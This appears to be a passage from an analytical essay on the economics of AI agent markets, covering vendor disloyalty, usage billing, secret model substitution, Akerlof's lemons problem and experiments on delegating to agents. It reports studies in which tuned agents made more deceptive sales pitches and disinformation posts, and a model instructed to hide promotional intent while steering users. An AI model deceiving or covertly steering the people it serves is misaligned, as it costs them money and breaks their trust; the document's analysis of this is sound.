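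The effects are smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different ways of training Llama. The 14% is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by a larger percentage, but its sales barely improved, so it isn't clear that the false claims won customers. In the social media setting, Qwen's disinformation rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79% of posts, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53% even though its posts became more popular.

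The experiment still supports the modest conclusion that a vendor can unintentionally make its agent less honest just by tuning it on what people pick. A chooser would not discover this by checking the system prompt for a rule that favours somebody.

### Billing by usage and cheaper models

Model makers usually charge by the token, a piece of text a few characters long, and many vendors pass this cost on by charging for each task or unit of work. Shahidi and colleagues expect that if more computing improves an agent's performance, prices may depend on how much computing the customer buys, which could be a lot for an important transaction. Charging by usage gives the vendor a reason to do too much work, even though it seems fair, while a flat subscription gives it a reason to do too little.

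Suppose the nth booking site an agent searches saves the traveller €2/n, and each search costs her €0.08. She would want the agent to stop after 25 sites, because the 26th would save her less than it costs. A vendor that profits from every search would rather the agent continue to 50. A vendor that charges a flat fee pays for each search itself and may have the agent stop at three. In both cases the traveller sees a booked hotel and has no easy way to tell how many searches were worthwhile.

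Overbilling goes further, because the customer pays for work that never happened. A customer can count the tokens in an answer, but not the hidden reasoning tokens that the provider also bills for. If an honest bill covers 1,000 visible tokens and 9,000 hidden ones, a provider that overstates the hidden part by 10% raises the bill by 9% without changing the answer.

A vendor can also promise one model and run a cheaper one. If the promised model costs the vendor €10 per million tokens and a smaller one costs €1, the swap saves the vendor €180 on 20 million tokens. This differs from openly routing requests between models, because the customer believes she is getting the larger model every time.

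An auditor could ask the vendor's product the same questions as the promised model, querying that model directly, and compare the answers. This works well if the vendor substitutes a cheaper model for every request, but badly if it does so only occasionally. Suppose the promised model answers 90% of the questions correctly and the cheaper one 80%. A vendor that uses the cheaper model for a fifth of requests would score 88%. The auditor would need about 3,800 questions for each side to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and even then the vendor's own prompts and tools might explain it. A customer who wants to rule out such practices therefore needs more than a sample of good answers, although a vendor's incentive to adopt them is not evidence that it has.

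### One vendor on both sides

A vendor may also sell its agent to both parties in a negotiation. Suppose a hotel uses a sales agent from the same company that supplies the traveller's booking agent. The traveller would pay up to €140 a night, the hotel would accept as little as €100, and the two agents negotiate a price in between. If the vendor takes 10% of the price, it earns €11 at €110 and €13 at €130, so it makes more money when the traveller pays more.

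Hadfield and Koh (2025) explain in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions in economics, that a person often does better by sending a negotiator who is less desperate to reach agreement than she is. She has to accept a human negotiator's temperament, but the designer of an AI agent can choose its preferences quite freely. A vendor that supplies agents to both sides therefore chooses how stubborn each one is. If it earns a fixed fee for every completed deal, it has reason to make both agents eager to settle, which would leave both customers without the tough negotiator they might have wanted.

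The vendor's access to both sides' information is a further problem, because an agent may get its customer a better price by holding back facts about them, as Shahidi and colleagues note. The vendor in the example may hold both the traveller's €140 limit and the hotel's €100 limit on its own servers. Even if it never passes either figure to the other side, tuning both agents on past deals could teach the hotel's agent how much this type of traveller will usually pay. The hotel is also likely to be the more valuable customer, with thousands of bookings a year against her one or two. Such a vendor won't necessarily betray her, and an agent with access to both limits could at least avoid negotiations that can't succeed.

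### What holds vendors back

However, disloyal vendors may lose customers. Shahidi and colleagues expect that worries about steering may reduce demand for agents that platforms provide to their own users. They also think platforms may rely more on subscriptions as agents learn to ignore advertising, which would make platforms' income depend less on sponsors.

A vendor's reputation protects the traveller only if she or somebody else is likely to find out that the agent steered her. Suppose she would bring the vendor €60 in future profit, and the vendor earns an extra €13 now by steering her to hotel B. If losing her business is the vendor's only concern, steering her loses money on average only when the chance that she notices and leaves is above 13/60, or about 22%. When Salvi and colleagues told their model to hide its intent, participants detected the promotion less than 10% of the time.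 At a 10% chance, the vendor would gain €13 now and lose an average of €6 in future profit.

The vendor's calculation changes if one discovery reaches many customers. A famous vendor may lose thousands of users after one news report, whereas a small one may be able to return to the store under another name. The risk of losing users may be one reason OpenAI has been careful with advertising in ChatGPT. It began testing ads there in January 2026, according to Maier and colleagues. The only audit of deployed chatbot ads that Pouryousef and colleagues know of found that ChatGPT shows ads below the answer, separate from the generated text.

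Even so, Schwab was a well-known firm in a regulated industry, and the conduct the SEC described lasted more than three years. The clients' lawsuit, which alleged up to $500 million in missed gains, failed because a judge ruled that a federal statute barred the court from hearing it, InvestmentNews reported. The SEC's $187 million penalty was more serious. Michael Kitces, a co-founder of the financial planning network XY Planning Network, estimated that it equalled all the revenue on $75 billion of assets in the robo-adviser.

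Subscriptions help by giving the vendor a reason to keep the traveller satisfied, but the vendor can still take commissions. Only a minority of users subscribe. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and a little over 50 million consumer subscribers, according to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), so roughly one user in 18 pays.

Biased recommendations can help buyers. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI adviser skews its recommendations in a way that pushes a monopolist's price down. But a vendor paid by commission has the opposite incentive, to skew recommendations in the seller's favor.

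Reputation and subscriptions probably work best for a large business customer, which has two advantages over a traveller booking one trip to Lisbon. A firm that books 5,000 hotel nights a year can have an employee check 100 of them against open-market prices, and its contract may be worth far more to the vendor than the commissions.

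## Why hidden quality can drive loyal agents out of the market

A firm that books thousands of hotel nights can pay someone to check on its agent. Most people who pick an agent from a store can't, so they have to treat loyal and disloyal agents alike. This harms the vendors of loyal agents as well as the buyers. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains why, using the example of used cars.

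### Akerlof's used cars

"Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Someone who has driven a car for a year has a good idea whether it is a lemon, but a stranger who wants to buy it doesn't. The stranger will pay only what an average car is worth. That is more than a lemon is worth but less than a good car is worth, so some owners of good cars decide not to sell. The average car for sale then gets worse, buyers lower their offers, and the owners of the next-best cars withdraw too.

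CORE Econ's *Asymmetric information*, part of an economics textbook, gives an example of ten cars worth $0, $1,000 and so on up to $9,000. Each owner will sell for anything above half of the car's value. Buyers start by offering the average value, $4,500, which isn't enough for the owner of the best car. The other nine cars have an average value of $4,000, so buyers offer that the next day, and the owner of the $8,000 car drops out as well. This continues until only the worthless car is left. The textbook adds that real markets don't literally unravel like this, but the example does show that there is no price at which the cars would trade as they would if buyers could see their quality.

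In Akerlof's own, more extreme example, quality *x* ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car should be sold. At a price *p*, only owners whose car is worth *p* or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer. Buyers would be paying more than the average car is worth to them at any price, so nobody buys a car.

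A seller who brings a good car to this market raises the average quality, and with it the price buyers will pay, but shares the benefit with every other seller. Akerlof also points out that dishonesty prevents honest trades as well as taking money from the buyers who are cheated.

Hidden quality doesn't always drive good products out of the market. In a CORE Econ exercise, six cars are worth $9,000 each and four are worth nothing. Buyers will pay the average value of $5,400, the owners of the good cars will accept $4,500, and all ten cars sell. The good cars leave the market only if the average value falls below what their owners will accept.

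### Loyal and disloyal agents at the same price

The argument applies to agents if vendors know whether their agent favours a partner and buyers don't. In an invented example, a loyal agent is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 70 to supply, because it searches widely and compares every room. A disloyal agent is worth 40 and costs 20.

If a share *s* of the agents on offer are loyal, and buyers know this share but can't tell which agents they are, the average agent is worth

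100*s* + 40(1 − *s*) = 40 + 60*s*

and buyers will pay no more than that. Loyal vendors need at least 70, so they stay only if *s* is at least one half. At a share of 60%, buyers pay up to 76 and both kinds of agent sell. At 40%, buyers pay up to 64 and the loyal vendors leave. Buyers who realise this then pay at most 40.

Unlike Akerlof's car market, this one survives, because the disloyal vendors still make a profit at a price of 40. A visitor to the store would see plenty of agents and customers, and no sign that the loyal agents had left.

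A loyal share above one half isn't stable either. At a price of 76, a loyal vendor earns 6 per customer and a disloyal one earns 56. New vendors therefore have a strong reason to offer disloyal agents, and existing loyal vendors have a reason to switch to them, so *s* tends to fall.

If the disloyal vendor also earns 15 per customer from third parties, such as hotel groups, it can break even at a price of 5.

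| | Loyal | Disloyal | Disloyal, with 15 from third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to the buyer | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Cost to supply | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Lowest price the vendor can afford | 70 | 20 | 5 |
| Buyer's gain at that price | 30 | 20 | 35 |

In a store where buyers expect an average agent to be worth 76, this vendor can charge 60, which no loyal vendor can match. A buyer who knew the vendors' costs would realise that an agent priced at 60 can't be loyal and would refuse to pay more than 40. But few buyers know what an agent costs to run, and a low price could have an innocent explanation, such as a launch offer.

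In the bottom row, even a fully informed buyer would prefer the subsidised disloyal agent at 5 to the loyal one at 70, because she gains 35 instead of 30. The same is true whenever the third-party income exceeds 10. The sponsors' money then keeps loyal agents out, and making quality visible would not bring them back, though it would still protect the buyer from paying 60 for an agent worth 40.

Price competition may also lower quality even when sellers have public reputations. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a market in which language models with hidden skills and public ratings bid for jobs. In each round, an agent could either bid or train to improve its skills. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, the agents undercut each other and trained less. When it tied pay to the quality of the work, they trained more.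 With prices hidden and a flat fee per job, the model with the largest market share, GPT-OSS-120B, won its jobs at 55% of the client's budget on average and trained in only 3% of rounds. The simulation modeled skill and included no disloyal agents, but it suggests that ratings alone may not make up for a flat fee and visible prices.

### What buyers can't judge even after use

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as a shirt of a certain colour, before they buy it, and an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only after they have tried it. They may never be able to judge a credence good, such as a car repair. A driver whose mechanic replaced a part usually can't tell whether the old part would have lasted.

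Akerlof's used car is an experience good, since its new owner soon learns whether it is a lemon. An agent has all of these kinds of quality. The traveller can compare prices before she installs one, and after her first trip she knows whether it books the right dates. But she doesn't find out whether it favoured a partner, because she never sees the room it passed over. So competence is mostly an experience good, while loyalty is mostly a credence good. A firm that audits its bookings makes loyalty closer to an experience good.

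Buyers of agents may fail to notice even a large difference in results. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial called Project Deal, in which AI models traded on behalf of people. The same bike sold for $38 when Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, handled the sale and for $65 when the larger Opus did. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.06 and 4.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The models differed in bargaining skill, and nobody had made either of them disloyal. If people don't notice a gap like that, they are unlikely to notice a 12.5% markup on a hotel room.

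An agent also differs from a used car because its vendor can change it after the sale. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, distinguish between an agent's hidden type, which causes adverse selection, and its hidden actions, which cause moral hazard. A client who can observe neither can base payment only on the result. Loyalty involves both problems, since the agent a traveller picks may already favour a partner, or its vendor may sign a deal with one a month later.

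The lemons argument applies only to qualities that buyers agree are better. Everyone who wants the cheapest suitable room would prefer a loyal agent, but a default such as booking non-refundable rates suits some people and not others. A buyer who can't see the default may end up with the wrong agent, but neither kind of agent lowers the other's price, since each is better for some buyers. Vendors also have some reason to be open about whom their agents suit, because badly matched customers tend to leave.

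Poor fit can leave people much worse off even when the agent is loyal. Chen and colleagues describe another trial, Project Swap, in which agents traded books for 201 people. By their own rankings of the books, participants ended up with a score of 0.55, when 0.89 was attainable. The shortfall was 85% due to agents representing people's preferences imprecisely. Better questions at the start might have helped these participants, whereas a law against commissions would not have.

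### Signals, tests and the price of overclaiming

Good sellers and their customers can counter the effects of hidden quality in several ways. In signalling, the seller does something that a bad seller would find too expensive to copy, such as offering a long guarantee. In screening, the buyer sets a test or offers terms that only good sellers will accept. Reputation makes a seller's past conduct affect its future sales. Economists also have a theory in which good sellers disclose their quality and buyers assume the worst of those who stay silent. Lecture notes from MIT describe this as roughly the inverse of the lemons principle.

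*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) applies these ideas to agents that hire other agents. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements of a live system. Mittal points out that MCP, the standard many plugins use, and the similar A2A standard let a provider list a skill but have no field for how often the skill works. A reliable provider and an unreliable one can therefore publish identical listings.

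In Mittal's model, each provider is either reliable or unreliable and knows which it is. Customers pay more the more reliable they believe a provider to be. An unreliable provider earns an extra amount *g* if customers think it is reliable. If claims cost nothing and nobody checks them, every provider will make the best claim, so customers learn nothing from the claims. No provider then has a reason to spend money on becoming reliable.

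A test can change this if it is harder for unreliable providers to pass. Say that passing costs a reliable provider *c*<sub>H</sub> and an unreliable one *c*<sub>H</sub> + *c*. The two kinds of provider separate if both of these conditions hold:

- *c*<sub>H</sub> ≤ *g*, so that a reliable provider finds the test worth taking
- *c*<sub>H</sub> + *c* > *g*, so that an unreliable one doesn't

If the test costs a reliable provider nothing, the only condition that matters is that overclaiming costs more than it gains (*c* > *g*). In Mittal's simulation, overclaiming stops being profitable at exactly that point, but the simulation uses invented reliabilities and no language models, so it only confirms the algebra.

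In the earlier example, buyers who could tell the agents apart would pay up to 100 for a loyal one and 40 for a disloyal one, so *g* is 60. Mittal shows that a provider will invest in quality only if the investment costs no more than *g* − *c*<sub>H</sub>, where *c*<sub>H</sub> is the test's cost to a high-quality provider. A loyal agent costs 50 more to supply than a disloyal one, so the test can cost the loyal vendor at most 10. If a disloyal agent also earns its vendor 15 from third parties, a loyal vendor gives up that 15 as well as spending the extra 50. The total of 65 is more than *g*, so no test can make loyalty profitable, however cheap or accurate.

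Mittal's argument probably works less well for loyalty than for competence. The agents in the paper overclaim because they overestimate their abilities, and an agent that can't summarise a contract will fail a hard test on contracts. A disloyal travel agent can find the cheapest room. If it or its vendor can recognise a test, passing costs only the commissions it gives up, perhaps €130 over ten bookings, and it can go back to steering afterwards. This makes *c* very small. Mittal accepts that protocols may be unable to solve the problem if nobody can build a credible test or if providers can easily change their identity, and loyalty seems close to that case.

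A better signal of loyalty would remove the income that makes disloyalty worthwhile. A vendor could promise by contract to pass every commission on to the user. This would cost a loyal vendor almost nothing and a disloyal one 15 per customer. But somebody would have to inspect the vendor's accounts, since the traveller can't know what the hotel group paid.

Some vendors are honest because they dislike lying, but that may not be enough to keep the market from failing. In *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals*, Streb and Torrens (2012) model sellers who are averse to lying. They find that honest sellers make trade more likely only if a further condition, which they call traceability, prevents arbitrage.

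### Repeat purchase, brands and free agents

The obvious objection to the lemons argument is that people buy more than once, so a vendor has a good name to protect.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, worked out what this protection costs. A seller with a good name can always cut quality, charge the old price once more and leave the market. It will resist only if staying good is profitable enough, so the price of a good product has to be above its cost:

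*p* = *c* + *r*(*c* − *c*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *c* is the cost of the good product (unrelated to Mittal's *c*), *c*<sub>0</sub> is the cost of the worst product on sale, and *r* is the interest rate over the time between purchases. In the agent example without third-party income, *c* is 70 and *c*<sub>0</sub> is 20. If the traveller books once a year and the interest rate is 5%, the price of a loyal agent must be 72.50, which is a small premium of 2.50 over cost for a guarantee of loyalty.

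However, this assumes that she always notices disloyalty after the trip. Shapiro also considers attributes that are hard to detect even after purchase, such as safety features. If the buyer notices disloyalty only with probability *d*, then *r* in the formula becomes *r*/*d*. If *d* is 10%, the premium rises from 2.50 to 25 and the loyal agent costs 95. The traveller would gain only 5 from it, compared with 20 from an openly disloyal agent priced at 20. She would prefer the loyal agent only if *d* were above 25%. For a firm that books every week, *r* is about 0.1%, so *d* would only need to be about 0.5%.

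Repeat purchase therefore works well against agents that book the wrong dates, but much less well against disloyal ones. It doesn't help when third parties pay so much that even an informed buyer would choose the disloyal agent.

Brands make reputation a stronger deterrent, because a company that sells many products under one name puts them all at risk when it cheats on one. But they also make it hard for newcomers to compete. In Shapiro's model, a new firm has to sell at the price of the worst product until it has proved its quality, so a new vendor of loyal agents would have to charge 20 for an agent that costs it 70. Akerlof also warns that the private institutions that deal with hidden quality can concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own".

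Brands may matter more for software than for cars. A good used car can serve only one buyer, but a vendor can run copies of a good agent for thousands of customers. In simulations by Chiu and colleagues, agents with top ratings won a disproportionate share of the jobs when each agent could take on many at once, especially when all the jobs required the same skill. This is a serious weakness in the lemons analogy, because a market doesn't need half of its agents to be loyal if one loyal agent can serve everyone and buyers can recognise it, though most buyers find it difficult to do so.

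Free agents don't fit Akerlof's mechanism either, because buyers' doubts can't lower a price that is already zero. Instead, the supply of free agents depends on which vendors can afford to give them away. In the example, a disloyal vendor can afford to if third parties pay it more than 20 per customer. A loyal vendor would need 70 from some other source, such as a subscription to another product. Stores that offer free agents therefore tend to attract sponsored ones, even if no buyer has become suspicious.

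But many free templates and skills cost their authors almost nothing to share. A user who wrote an expense-sorting skill for her own work and then published it earns no commission and has no reason to leave when prices are low. The skill may still fit other people badly, because she chose its defaults for herself.

### When rival vendors' biases cancel out

The most hopeful reply to Akerlof is *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025). It proves that even when every vendor is disloyal, competition between them can serve a user about as well as a perfectly loyal agent would, provided that they are disloyal in sufficiently different ways.

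Their example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. The same idea applies if two hotel groups each offer a booking agent. Each group's payoff is the traveller's benefit, plus 10 if she stays in one of its hotels. If every hotel belongs to one of the groups, the average of their payoffs is her benefit plus 5 wherever she stays, so the biases cancel out even though neither agent is loyal.

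The traveller tries both agents and then uses the better one for all her trips. In equilibrium, that agent serves her at least as well as a loyal one would. If it served her worse, either group could win her over by offering a fully loyal agent. Neither group wants to change its agent in equilibrium, so each would have to be at least as happy with her current bookings as with a loyal agent's. The average of the two groups' payoffs would then be at least as high under her current bookings. But that average equals her own benefit plus 5, so her benefit would also be at least as high, which contradicts the assumption that the agent served her worse.

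In general, the user's interests must be close to some weighted average of the vendors' interests, with no negative weights. If the gap is at most *ε*, she loses at most 2*ε* compared with a perfectly loyal agent. This condition gets easier to meet as more vendors with different biases join the market.

It can also fail in ordinary ways. If some hotels are independent, no vendor has a reason to promote them. The average payoff is then her benefit plus 5 at a group's hotel but only her benefit at an independent one, and she can lose up to 5 per booking. If both vendors earn more from expensive rooms, their shared bias doesn't cancel out. The model also assumes that each vendor cares where she stays even if she uses its rival's agent. This is true of a hotel group, but not of a vendor that earns commission only on bookings it makes.

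Collina and colleagues tested the condition by giving a language model 100 rewordings of the same instructions. For ethical judgements, the best weighted combination of the answers had about half the squared error of the best single version. For film ratings, the error was more than 70% lower. This is good evidence that accidental differences between models can cancel out, but we can learn little from it about commissions, which may push every vendor in the same direction.

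The biggest obstacle is that the user must know how well each agent serves her. In the proof, a vendor that switches to a loyal agent wins the traveller because she can see that it is better. If loyalty is a credence good, she can't see this, so the vendor gains nothing by switching. Collina and colleagues suggest that users learn about an agent from how it has responded to them and others in the past. This may be realistic for the quality of medical advice, but it is less so for a hotel that the agent left out. The proof also assumes that vendors stick to the behaviour they have chosen, whereas a real vendor can change its agent's ranking after the user has made her choice. The result therefore describes what competition could achieve if buyers had a reliable way to evaluate agents, and it doesn't refute Akerlof.

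*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to users who want different things. It finds that competition can serve each user well if vendors can offer each of them a different version of the agent. When every user gets the same version, the same condition is no longer enough. A vendor may withhold useful information from everyone because it dislikes what some users would do with it, and all users can end up badly served. Adding a user can also spoil a market that previously worked.

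A store agent with one configuration for all customers resembles this second case, while an assistant that remembers its user resembles the first. Personalisation has a drawback, however, when users can't judge loyalty. The memory that helps an agent suit a traveller better also holds information about how much she can afford, and models in the flight-booking tests tended to use such information in the sponsor's favour.

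## What people notice when they choose or are given an agent

The hopeful result by Collina and colleagues depends on users being able to tell which agent serves them better. In experiments, people make good use of a simple label, but they learn little from experience and hardly notice when a weaker agent costs them money. Most of these experiments varied the agents' skill rather than their goals, so there is less evidence on hidden mismatches than there first seems to be.

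### Picking from a pool with bad systems in it

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) recruited 330 people online for a small laboratory version of Akerlof's market. Each participant made 30 decisions: ten about whether a photo showed signs of skin cancer, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. For each one, they could answer themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence.

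The AI systems were simulated. A good one was right 90% of the time and a bad one 15%, much worse than tossing a coin. The pool contained three, six or nine bad systems, depending on the group. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score, either high or low. A separate group of 30 people, whose pool had nine bad systems, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which let them identify the good system with certainty.

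Every good system had a high accuracy score, but so did a third of the bad ones, like a product that does well on a benchmark and badly everywhere else. A low score therefore always meant a bad system, while a high score left some doubt. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system with a high score is good:

P(good | high score) = (1 − *λ*)*γ* / ((1 − *λ*)*γ* + *λβ*)

Here *λ* is the share of bad systems, *γ* is the chance that a good system has a high score (1 in this case), and *β* is the chance that a bad one does (1/3). With six bad systems out of ten, the formula gives 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or two thirds. Counting gives the same answer, since four good systems and two bad ones have high scores.

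This is enough to change what a participant should do. Erlei and colleagues assumed people are right 55% of the time on their own, which earns them 16.5 coins per decision. A good system earns 27 and a bad one 4.5. Picking blindly from the middle pool earns 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins on average, 3 fewer than deciding alone. Picking a system with a high score earns 2/3 × 27 + 1/3 × 4.5 = 19.5, 3 more than deciding alone.

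The same calculation gives the rest of this table, which shows the average gain per decision from using an AI system. Erlei and colleagues report the figures in brackets.

| Bad systems in the pool | Names only | Accuracy score | Accuracy and data quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 3.75 (4.5) | 7.69 (8.79) | Not tested |
| 6 of 10 | −3 (−3) | 3 (3) | Not tested |
| 9 of 10 | −9.75 (−8.25) | −6.38 (−4.88) | 10.5 (12) |

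The printed figures don't follow from the paper's stated parameters, except in the middle row. They would be correct if people were right 50% of the time on their own and the two smaller shares of bad systems were one third and two thirds. The signs are the same either way, so the predictions about who should use the AI systems still hold.

The paper is also inconsistent about how often the bad systems err. In one passage their accuracy is 15%, and in another their error rate is 15%. Erlei and colleagues must have meant the first, because a system with 85% accuracy would easily beat most participants, and nobody would need to avoid it. The results also fit this reading. In the pool with nine bad systems, people with full information earned about 91 coins more per ten decisions than people who saw only names. That is roughly the gap to expect if bad systems are right 15% of the time, and about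 three times the gap if they are right 85% of the time.

A participant who is right 55% of the time and wants as many coins as possible should always use the AI systems when three are bad. When nine are bad, she should never use them unless she has full information. Participants did delegate less when more systems were bad, but they adjusted far too little. Across the groups with and without accuracy scores, they delegated about 60% of decisions with three bad systems, 48% with six and 33% with nine.

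Participants overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates did not improve significantly over time, even though they found out after every decision whether the answer was right. The experiment made learning harder than it usually is, because the pool changed after each decision and nobody could find a good system and stay with it. But the feedback also made learning easier, since a traveller gets none like it about her agent's loyalty.

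The accuracy score didn't significantly change how often people used an AI system, but it helped them choose better ones. Participants who saw it earned about 36 more coins per ten decisions when the pool had three bad systems and about 24 more when it had six. With nine, the gain was only 8 coins and not statistically significant, probably because three of the four high-scoring systems in that pool were bad.

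Participants with full information delegated just 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could pick a system that was right 90% of the time. They should have kept a decision only if they expected to do even better themselves, and delegating so little lost them an average of 147 coins. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may be overconfident, want to stay in control or distrust AI for reasons that a quality score doesn't address, but the experiment can't separate these explanations, and the group had only thirty people. Still, the result is discouraging for honest vendors, since people kept many decisions for themselves even when they knew which systems were good.

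All of this concerns competence. Erlei and colleagues exclude alignment with human values from their definition of quality, and none of the simulated systems favoured anyone. Their formula still shows why an accuracy score would be useless for detecting disloyalty. A travel agent that favours a partner hotel reads prices and dates as accurately as a loyal one, so it gets a high score just as often. In that case *β* equals *γ*, the two cancel out, and the chance that an agent with a high score is loyal is 1 − *λ*, the same as before anyone saw the score.

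### Being given a weaker negotiator

People don't always choose their own agent. An employee may get whichever one her firm has approved, and a customer may get whichever model the vendor currently runs. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the trial in which the same broken bike sold for $38 or $65. In that trial, the company secretly gave some of its own staff a weaker agent than it gave others.

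In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office who had things to sell, and gave each $100 to spend. Its Claude model interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. Each person's answers went into their agent's system prompt. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without checking back with their owners.

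Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants exchanged real goods in only one of the all-Opus versions, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. They didn't know which version was real, or that the models differed, until they had completed a survey.

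Anthropic assigned the models at random and each person's instructions stayed the same, so the differences in results are good evidence that the model mattered. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so a buyer with Haiku lost about 12% of that, which is close to what the partner hotel cost the traveller.

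The participants hardly noticed a difference between the two models, even though the survey showed them the results of all four versions, far more than an ordinary customer would see. They rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair and were only slightly more satisfied with Opus's deals, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This finding calls for caution because opposite complaints can average out to a score near the middle of the fairness scale, which ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The survey was also small, with 61 of the 69 participants starting it and 52 finishing. As a more direct measure, participants ranked the four bundles of goods they would have ended up with. Of the 28 who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus bundle and 11 preferred the Haiku one.

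With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. The data are compatible with anywhere from 42% to 76% of people preferring the better agent's results. So Anthropic didn't show that people noticed the difference, but this doesn't prove that they can't.

Some failures are also easier to notice than others. One participant's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned, which he must have noticed without a survey prompting him. Losing a couple of dollars on a secondhand item is much harder to notice, because there is no obvious right price. A vendor who wanted to take a commission without annoying customers would therefore do better to keep to small losses of this kind.

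The participants' instructions made little difference to the prices they got. Some asked for a friendly agent and others for one that would start with very low offers. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and the difference was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for this. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less. A person who suspects that her agent is getting poor deals may therefore not be able to fix this by telling it to bargain harder.

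Like the simulated systems, Opus and Haiku differed in competence, not in goals. Participants also didn't choose between them, so the trial can't show whether people would have picked the better model if they could have compared the two beforehand.

### Choosing between agents that want different things

An older experiment bears more directly on goals. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) had people choose an agent to play a game in which selfishness can ruin everyone. The agents were simple programs with fixed rules, not language models.

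Six players each start with 40 units of money and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pot in each of ten rounds. If the pot reaches 120, they all keep what they have left. If it falls short, they have a 90% chance of losing that money. When everyone gives 2 per round, the group reaches exactly 120 and each player keeps 20. Players are tempted to give nothing because they keep all 40 if the other five make up the difference.

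Ninety people, mostly students in Brussels, each chose one of five agents to play for them:

- one that always gives 0
- one that always gives 2
- one that always gives 4
- a "compensator", which gives only if the other five gave 10 or less in total in the previous round
- a "reciprocal" agent, which gives only if they gave 10 or more

The participants could see how each agent would behave, but the agents were labeled only with letters and were not described as fair or selfish. Nobody could switch agents once the game began. In another version, 48 people configured their own agent by setting five values, such as how much to give in the first round. Fernández Domingos and colleagues compared both versions with groups from an earlier experiment in which people played for themselves.

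| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| People themselves | 12 | 8 (67%) |
| Agents that people chose | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Agents that people customised | 8 | 7 (88%) |

Choosing an agent seems to have helped, but the sample is too small to be sure. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 8 of 12 and 13 of 15 would still appear about 36% of the time. Customised agents did no better than ready-made ones, but with only eight groups, a difference would have been hard to detect.

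When people could see what an agent would do, they mostly picked one that suited their aims. Participants chose the agent that always gives 4 and the reciprocal agent more often than a model of human play predicted, and less often chose the agent that gives nothing. In the preprint of the study, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) report that most participants said they wanted to maximise the group's chance of success rather than their own benefit.

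This finding concerns goals, at least loosely, since an agent that always gives 0 and one that always gives 4 carry out different policies equally well. But there was no hidden mismatch, because participants could read the policy before they chose.

Even so, most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time, which fits the reluctance to delegate in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues. More of those who had customised their agent were willing to delegate again, and Fernández Domingos and colleagues take this to suggest that customisation builds trust. That is slightly worrying, because a vendor can offer many settings and still withhold the one that matters. A travel agent could let its user choose seats, meals and departure times while its preference for a partner hotel stayed in the system prompt.

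In a third version of the game, people judged agents whose rules they couldn't see. Each group had three people and three agents, and most participants couldn't tell which players were which. Afterwards, 80% of the people in failed groups believed that the humans had contributed more, although the agents had given slightly more. In successful groups, 48% believed this, although the agents had given about 8% more. These are the views of only 48 people, and they concern other players' agents rather than their own. But they suggest that people can wrongly suspect agents of selfishness, so suspicion is a poor substitute for information.

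### When people write the rules themselves

Someone who distrusts ready-made agents might build one instead, but a larger follow-up shows how this can go wrong. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar online game with 460 people in 115 groups of four. The target was 80, and a group that missed it had a 50% chance of losing its remaining money. Participants either played for themselves or programmed an agent, and nobody could pick a finished one.

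In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups with agents reached the target (59%), compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played directly (84%). The difference came mainly from the version where players could give any whole number from 0 to 4. When players could give only 0, 2 or 4, the success rates did not differ significantly, even though the groups with agents contributed more.

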